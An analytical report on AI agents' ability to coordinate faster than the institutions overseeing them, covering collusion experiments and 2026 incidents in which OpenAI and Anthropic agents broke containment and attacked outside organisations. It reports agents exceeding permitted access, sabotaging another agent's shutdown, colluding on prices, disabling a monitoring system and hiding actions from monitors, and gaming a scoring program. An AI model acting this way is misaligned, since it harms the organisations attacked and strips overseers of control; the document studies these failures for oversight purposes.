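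Suppose a ruler takes 3 from the farmers and gives 1 of it to the merchants. A protest costs each group 1 and works only if both join. The farmers would gladly pay 1 to get 3 back, but they can't win alone. A successful protest would cost the merchants 1 plus the gift, so they should join only if they expect the ruler to rob them next. In Weingast's view, democracy lasts when officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits, which they will if they expect both groups to resist any breach.

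Clear public rules help people agree on what counts as a breach. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that law can work without a strong central enforcer if ordinary people use the same standard to decide who has offended and punish offenders by refusing to deal with them. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, apply a similar idea to a ruler's own officials. An official ordered to violate someone's rights has to guess whether his colleagues would carry out the order. A law can help officials make the same guess if everyone knows the law and knows that everyone else knows it.

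The economist Roger Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* explains political institutions as a choice of one arrangement among several self-sustaining ones. If that is right, a government has an advantage over rebels that does not depend on speed. Its officials already know whom to obey, while the rebels still have to agree on a leader, a plan and a day.

### Would copies of an AI agent wait for each other?

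That advantage might be much smaller against AI agents. People find it hard to rebel together because they have different aims, can't talk safely and don't know what the others would do. Copies of one AI system may have the same aims and be able to send each other thousands of words in a second. A copy can also predict fairly well whether the others would join it by considering what it would do in their place.

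If copies all have nearly the same threshold, they will tend to act together or not at all. Suppose each would join as soon as one other copy began, but none would go first on purpose. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a copy may occasionally do something the others don't. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting by accident on a given day, a company with 100 copies has a 1 per cent chance that day of at least one starting and all the others joining. With 10,000 copies, the chance is 63 per cent.

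An overseer can try to keep copies of an AI from communicating, as governments have done with dissidents, but this can fail. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents found ways to act together even though the company meant to keep them separate.

The similarity of copies also helps the overseer. A developer can put a copy of an AI system through a thousand different temptations and erase its memory after each one, which no police force can do to a citizen. What the developer learns applies to all the other copies, unless the system can tell a test from the real thing. In that case the developer has the shah's problem, because good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of what the agents would do if they thought they could win.

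Conspiracies among people often fail because someone talks. If 100 people are in a plot, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is only 0.6 per cent. With 100 copies of an AI system that all reason alike, the chance could be close to 95 per cent, because if one copy decides to stay silent, the others probably will too.

This is a good reason for an institution to use systems from rival makers. The systems' aims may conflict, and each maker would be glad to see its system expose a competitor's. But developers train their systems on much of the same text, and sometimes on one another's output, so systems from different makers may be more alike than they seem.

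Some AI systems may also prefer things as they are. An agent whose job is to prepare tax returns needs a tax office, and one whose training gave it a strong respect for law might refuse to join a revolt, whatever the others did. Granovetter gives people who would never riot a threshold of 100 per cent. Many such agents would make a general revolt unlikely, but not a smaller one. If 1 per cent of a million agents took part, that would still be 10,000.

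### How agents behave together in tests

Experiments suggest that AI systems can cooperate against someone else's interests, but also that they differ a good deal in how they cooperate. In a 2025 study, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic into tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or cheat. Google's models exploited trusting opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores. Anthropic's were the quickest to forgive. Companies have since replaced all these models, but the result counts against the idea that AI systems will automatically form one side.

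Rivals can still make a deal. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs described a simulation in which several AI agents each ran a vending machine and tried to make the most money. Claude Opus 4.6 recruited its three competitors into a price-fixing agreement, with standard items at $2.50 and water at $3. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers, so it acted against its partners as well as its customers. This was ordinary commercial collusion, and the agent may have regarded the simulation as a game.

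*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) describes an experiment closer to rebellion. Yujin Potter and colleagues gave seven models tasks that, if done properly, would lead to the shutdown of another AI agent. Nobody asked the models to protect the other agent, and they knew only how it had treated them in the past. Some made deliberate errors or changed the settings that controlled the shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash interfered about 15 per cent of the time when the other agent had been uncooperative, and almost always when it had been cooperative. The models may have been imitating the loyalty in human stories rather than pursuing a goal of their own, but a company that uses one AI system to supervise another would have the same problem either way.

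Collusion can be hard to recognise. *Colosseum* (2026) is a framework for auditing it among agents that are supposed to work for a common goal. It measures both what the agents say and what they do, using regret for their actions, which is how far a result falls short of the best possible one. Suppose five agents divide up deliveries that would take the team 100 minutes under the best plan. If two of them secretly keep the easy streets for themselves, the team may need 120 minutes while those two finish early. Ordinary mistakes would also waste time, but they wouldn't keep favouring the same two agents.

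*Colosseum* uses another language model to judge the agents' conversations. It also opens a secret channel between some of the agents and observes how the group's behaviour changes. An overseer needs evidence from both conversations and behaviour, because agents might plot without carrying out the plan, or help each other without saying anything that reveals it.

None of these experiments had thousands of agents deciding whether to turn on an institution, so nobody knows what such agents' thresholds would be. But the results make it unwise to assume that AI agents will be as bad at joining forces as people are.

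### The race to drop slow control

Governments and companies have a coordination problem of their own. A company that makes its AI agents wait for human review loses time, and a competitor that skips the review can overtake it. The table shows this as a prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs. The first number in each pair is company A's payoff, and the second is company B's.

| | B keeps the review | B drops the review |
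|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the review** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A drops the review** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its review, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If B drops its review, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 otherwise. So A does better without the review whatever B does, and B is in the same position. They both drop their reviews and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping them.

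The two companies can do better if they expect to play many rounds, because each can punish the other by dropping its own review later. Suppose there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round, and that a company which catches its competitor cheating never trusts it again. With these payoffs, a company gains by cheating only if its competitor takes more than ten rounds to notice. Inspectors therefore have ten months to detect cheating if a round lasts a month, but only 30 days if AI speeds up development so that a round lasts three days. A slow institution can keep an agreement with its rivals, but only if its inspectors work quickly enough for the pace of development.

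The payoffs might also be wrong. Suppose uncontrolled AI is so dangerous to its owner that a company that drops its review alone gets 2 instead of 4. Then each company wants to keep its review unless the other drops its own. This changes the prisoner's dilemma into something more like the crowd in the square, where people would act together but nobody wants to be first. A credible promise may then be enough for both companies to keep their reviews. Which game they are in depends partly on how dangerous their leaders believe the technology is. A leader who thinks the risk is small still believes the original payoffs apply.

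Armed forces feel this pressure most strongly. The American fighter pilot John Boyd described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and argued that the side that completes the cycle faster leaves the enemy responding to a situation that no longer exists. A missile flying just above the waves may come into a ship's view about 25 kilometres away. It then arrives in less than 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, or less than 30 seconds at 900. Many warships therefore carry guns that can find and shoot at such missiles without waiting for an order each time.

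This is a strong case for speed in missile defence, but acting fast can also lead to deadly mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The argument is weaker for decisions where a mistake would do more harm than a delay. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries keep some of these weapons on submarines, which an enemy can't easily destroy in a first attack, so neither has to respond within minutes to be able to respond at all. Rivals can agree to slow control more easily when slowness won't make them lose.

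### Attempts to set a common pace

By 2026 some AI companies were saying openly that they were in this kind of trap. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its most advanced systems more slowly. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination within the industry, and international cooperation.

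Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who would have the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised the same step. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work. Others in the industry, including Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, preferred good engineering inside the companies to a slowdown.

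The commitments address only a small part of the problem Amodei described. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic may find out that the company is moving too fast, but can't slow it down, let alone its competitors. Amodei thinks that the democracies' perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far they can slow down, and that the more ambitious kinds of global agreement are unlikely. Waiting is also expensive for Anthropic because it has so much computing to pay for. The Information, a technology news site, estimates that the company signed deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

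Companies may also fear competition law if they agree on a pace among themselves. Governments forbid competitors from agreeing to restrict output because this usually harms customers, and a court could see a joint promise to release AI systems more slowly in much the same way. A government can remove this obstacle by setting the pace itself or approving the agreement.

The American government chose a milder approach. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It covers checks on how each company works, including internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but does not limit how fast the company moves. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle"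 AI. On 4 October he named his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

After a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced on 25 September that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments use different names for the dialogue, but the channel could be useful even before they agree on pace, because each side would have less reason to interpret an accident as an attack.

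### A first step that needs no partner

In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues try to get around the problem of who goes first by asking AI companies to start with a step that each can take alone without slowing down. A company would publish the names of the people who can stop a training run or a release, and say whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. It would also publish how long each new system took to build and how long independent reviewers needed to check it.

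Suppose a company builds a new system every four months, while its only review team needs six months to check one. After a year, the company has built three systems and the team has finished checking one. After two years, the figures are six and three. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for building on systems whose problems nobody has yet worked out. They don't claim that checking must always be quicker than building, and a short review can be excellent. But a growing backlog is a warning, and the company should say in advance what has to be finished before it takes the next step.

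Publishing these things may not change much. The paper predicts that every laboratory will express support and that much of what they publish will be fluent but impossible to check. It argues that customers will prefer a supplier who can show who checked a system and who could have stopped it. That seems plausible for a hospital, which has to justify its decisions to patients and regulators, but less plausible for dangerous work inside a laboratory, where no customer is involved. Three of the authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in greater demand for such review.

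Their later steps are more demanding. A supervisor whom the company doesn't pay directly and can't dismiss would have the power to halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. But that power isn't enough if the supervisor doesn't use it. The Swiss bank regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

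No company wants to accept such a supervisor while its competitors carry on without one. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest a contract that binds nobody until a set number of laboratories have signed. Suppose four laboratories would each accept a supervisor if the other three did. None of them can safely promise first, but all four can sign a contract that takes effect only with the fourth signature. Such a contract would also help the crowd in Granovetter's model, whose members act only once enough others have.

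The contract works for companies that want to slow down together, but not for a company that would rather be the only one outside it, since that company gains most when all the others have signed. A laboratory facing a costly halt could also leave the agreement or move its work to another country. The paper acknowledges this and concludes that lasting control will need laws. A law binds unwilling companies too, but only within one country, so governments then face the same coordination problem that the companies couldn't solve.

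### What rivals notice about one another

Competition is dangerous when it punishes caution, but it also protects people, because companies may have reasons to look for faults in their competitors' systems that they lack for their own. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's models and published what they found. Hostile governments can also check each other. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites.

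Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a still older case. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks belonged to a clearing house, an association that settled payments between them. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined its books, published the result, and suspended or expelled members that failed the examination. The banks competed for customers, but each knew that one bank's collapse could frighten everyone's depositors. AI companies may also come to fear each other's failures if the public blames all of them for one company's accident.

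Several independent institutions are also harder to deceive than one, for the same reason divided duties help inside a single institution. A system that misleads an American regulator still has to deal with European regulators, insurers, investors and customers, who look at different things. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend this arrangement, in which several centres each hold some power and watch one another. It would also protect against the rulers themselves, since a single body that controlled all advanced AI could abuse that power, and nobody would be strong enough to oppose it.

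More rivals can make people safer when the task is to discover a danger, since only one of them has to notice it, but less safe when the task is to contain a danger, since all of them may have to succeed. If five institutions each have an independent 30 per cent chance of spotting a problem, the chance that at least one does is 83 per cent. If five companies each have an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping control of a system that could do worldwide harm, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent. It is therefore sensible to have many competing inspectors and few laboratories doing the most dangerous work, but a race with weak supervision tends to produce few inspectors and many such laboratories.

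## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents outran their overseers

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, in some cases months earlier. The companies had been testing or training these agents and thought the agents were cut off from the internet. The incidents give a rough idea of how long slow institutions take to notice what fast agents are doing, and what the institutions can still do once they know.

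### Four incidents and their dates

In all four incidents in the table, AI agents reached external computer systems their developers had not meant them to reach, and in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases they broke in. Hugging Face is a company that stores and shares AI models and data for other developers.

| Incident | Act | Discovery | Disclosure | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI stops the tests on 20 July |
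| OpenAI agents access an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September, to the Australian government | OpenAI apologises |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July to the organisations, 30 July to the public | Anthropic stops all hacking tests on 23 July |
| An OpenAI model gets online during a training run | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October |

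In July, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own agents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest breach to April without giving the day, so Anthropic took at least 85 days to discover it. OpenAI was much quicker in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so it must have paused training on the day of the incident.

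The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, is harder to interpret. OpenAI reportedly told the government about the access 84 days after it happened, but it isn't clear how much of that time OpenAI took to notice the access and how much it took to report it. According to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for unintended access to Australian government sites and admitted that the company had responded badly.

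### Warnings before the July attack

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. According to its technical report, agents began exchanging messages on an improvised board in May, although the company meant to keep them apart. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, a day after agents had taken over an internal service. Staff traced the activity to a test of hacking skills, but the people on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Another alarm came on 5 July, and staff took the service offline the same day. They let the tests resume on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were on the internet again.

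Staff responded quickly by the standards of a large company. The June alarm came two weeks before the attack, and they investigated it promptly but came to the wrong conclusion. A faster institution with the same judgement would have made the same mistake sooner. In July they repaired the damage quickly, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

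The staff had a difficult judgement to make, because a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Anthropic had a similar problem with its training exercises. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty exercises as false alarms. In the spring it was also producing new exercises faster than its systems could check them.

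### The nine days in July

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI found out because the agents were also attacking it. On 19 July, activity in its research systems set off an alarm, and a day later staff found that the agents held passwords or similar credentials stolen from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators had meanwhile found the name of an OpenAI server, so the two companies would probably have discovered the connection eventually.

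OpenAI asked outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or about one every six seconds on average. A person supervising the board would not have had time to read most of the messages, let alone think about them.

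The State of California later sued OpenAI over the attack. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026), the complaint lists about 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds across the whole group of agents. OpenAI took nine days to discover the attack, by which time the hostile actions had been over for a week. The speed ratio was therefore about 63,000, compared with 360 in the earlier example.

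The earlier limit on feedback delay means that an overseer who simply reacts after nine days can stabilise errors only if the errors take more than about six days to double. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator-level access in several parts of its systems.

Even afterwards, it was hard to find out what had happened. The best independent account of the attack depends partly on AI systems and partly on OpenAI, the company under investigation. To produce it, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They didn't check OpenAI's account of its own response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from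 their report, though METR says that no important removal went unmentioned.

### Incidents nobody was looking for

Anthropic discovered its breaches by reviewing old tests, not through an alarm. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, to check whether the same thing had happened to its own models. It found suspicious records that day and all three breaches by the next. The delay of almost three months therefore came from not looking sooner.

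Anthropic was able to contact two of the three victim organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

One reason for the delay was that Anthropic usually checked only a sample of its test records. Six of the 141,006 runs that it reviewed in July had led to a breach. A company that reads a random 1 per cent of such records has about a 6 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. AI systems can read all of them, and Anthropic has since expanded this kind of monitoring. A fast automatic check had already helped in one of the breaches, when another organisation's security system removed harmful software about an hour after Claude put it online. By then, 15 real computers had run it.

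OpenAI's list of known incidents kept growing through the autumn. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes one that OpenAI had not disclosed and that the public learned about from Reuters. Later in September, OpenAI published six more under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it added four involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these critical, but months had passed before it discovered or disclosed them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

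By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many of these organisations may not have known about the activity before then. Any delay in telling them would also have delayed a response by their governments.

### What the companies could still do

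Once OpenAI knew about the attack, it had no trouble deciding to stop the agents, but stopping them took longer. In the first hours of 20 July, staff shut the message board, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began to block the test throughout the company. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July they found one more version still running and turned it off too. OpenAI owned or rented all the computers involved, and nobody disputed its right to turn the models off, yet it needed nine days to find everything it wanted to stop.

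The companies then slowed some of their work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and that its largest planned training runs were still on hold on 18 August. In a post that month, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic briefly stopped its internal hacking tests, stopped the external ones for longer, and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. By 31 August, most of this training had resumed.

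During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. It had already cut most of the connections through which a model might reach the internet, but kept a few for jobs such as logging. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI said the agents found weaknesses in almost every service it had kept. When training resumed on 1 October, the most advanced models no longer had any internet access, and OpenAI intends to keep it that way until it thinks its safeguards are good enough. The public learned that the pause had ended about three weeks later, on 23 October, when OpenAI explained these changes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

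In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* confirmed in November that the company had held it back. Shelving the model caused fairly little disruption, since no customers relied on it yet.

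Some of the new controls can act before a person does. For its hacking tests, Anthropic built a classifier, an AI system that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious ones. If an agent tries to break out, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It works like the stock exchanges' price bands, except that it has to judge what an agent is trying to do instead of measuring a price.

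### What governments could still do

Governments moved more slowly than the companies. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of the month an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies. That inquiry had apparently begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI, with witnesses from the AI labs and people who had recently left them.

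California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, demanded documents later that month, and sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company disclosed the attack. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. He accuses it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the state wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

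No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI replies that it has investigated the incidents openly, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

A lawsuit filed four months later can't help Hugging Face much, but it may change how OpenAI and its competitors run their next tests. The complaint also shows how much the state depends on the company for information. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its demands with published material, blog posts and a few dozen partly blacked-out messages. A court can order a company to hand over more documents, but they may not exist if nobody at the company knows what its agents did.

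Outside evaluators could reduce this dependence. Inc. Russia describes a trial programme that gives four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to OpenAI's experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. But Apollo Research may study only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material.

### Did authority hold?

One interpretation of these events is that OpenAI and Anthropic failed to detect what their agents were doing but kept the power to stop them. When the companies learned what had happened, they stopped tests, turned off models, paused training and cancelled a release, and no agent prevented them. On this view, they mainly need better detection. OpenAI noticed the September incident within a day, which suggests that the companies can improve detection, though a single case is weak evidence.

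A less comfortable reading is that authority held only because the agents did not contest it and the harm was limited. OpenAI first ordered a stop a week after the attack ended. According to METR, the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why so many ended at about the same time. So OpenAI stopped later tests, but not the attack. It also learned little about its power over the agents, because none of them tried to resist the order.

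There are also signs that agents can interfere with the systems meant to control them. In October, Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* that agents had switched off a system meant to catch their misbehaviour. According to TechSpot's headline on the September incident, OpenAI's kill switch failed, though the company still contained the incident. According to Forlini's headline, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" in one of the cases that OpenAI disclosed in September. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood Research has verified this.

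The effects of a run also sometimes lasted after it ended. On 19 July, agents from a different model regained administrator access inside OpenAI using what earlier agents had left behind. An overseer who turns off every copy of an agent may therefore still have to find everything the copies changed.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls what happened a "significant loss of control", because the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports his remarks and says a United Nations panel defines the term as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Between 11 and 20 July OpenAI neither directed nor constrained the agents attacking Hugging Face. It could probably have stopped them if it had known about them, but it didn't know, so it had no reliable way to stop them.

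For July, the more cautious reading fits the dates better, but that doesn't mean the agents would have won a contest. They were running on OpenAI's computers, and the company could have cut the power to a whole cluster if it had to. It began rebuilding the compromised cluster from scratch, which is slow and expensive but doesn't require outthinking the agents.

The companies also had time to respond because the harm was limited. Hugging Face's security team reportedly spent two weeks dealing with the attack. The company could replace its stolen credentials, but it could not undo the copying of the private code and data that the agents had downloaded. Russell points out that something similar could easily happen in financial markets, where a delay of nine days might be disastrous.

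### What the agents were trying to do

METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the program that scored their test worked, rather than to steal the answers. This differs from the first reports, such as Fortune's (2026) in July, which said the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. The same article quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

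Many of the agents had tasks that a mistake had made impossible. They soon found a way to produce the right answers, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents attacked another company partly to learn about this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built. They recognised that the attack went beyond their task but went ahead, and some risked their own scores to gather information for the group.

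Training may explain much of this. OpenAI had trained the model that did most of the damage to be persistent and to work with other agents. Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its environment and attacked other systems to get a better score, while Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This supports the idea that agents can become dangerous when they learn to put too much weight on passing tests, although Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause.

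Anthropic's own breaches look even less like a bid for power. The company had told its models that they had no internet access, so they mistook real computers for part of the exercise. One model continued after realising that its target was real, another talked itself out of that conclusion, and the newest stopped. Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing its own goal, but it later criticised their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

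These motives are only partly reassuring. The agents at OpenAI gathered passwords, administrator rights and hundreds of helpers because these were useful for passing a test, so an agent doesn't have to value power for its own sake to start collecting it. But a good score would have satisfied them, so they had little reason to keep a foothold after their runs ended or to fight the people who turned them off. The incidents therefore can't show how well a company could stop a system that wanted lasting power.

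The evidence about motives is also limited. METR relied largely on what the agents wrote while working, and in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised what it was doing. All of this tampering was small in scale and meant to fool the scoring program, but a system that sought power could use the same skill on its overseers.

Such a system would also be less likely to appear in the record. The July agents acted conspicuously, attacked their own developer and discussed their plans in thousands of messages that investigators could read later. An agent that wanted to keep power for a long time would have good reasons to avoid all three.
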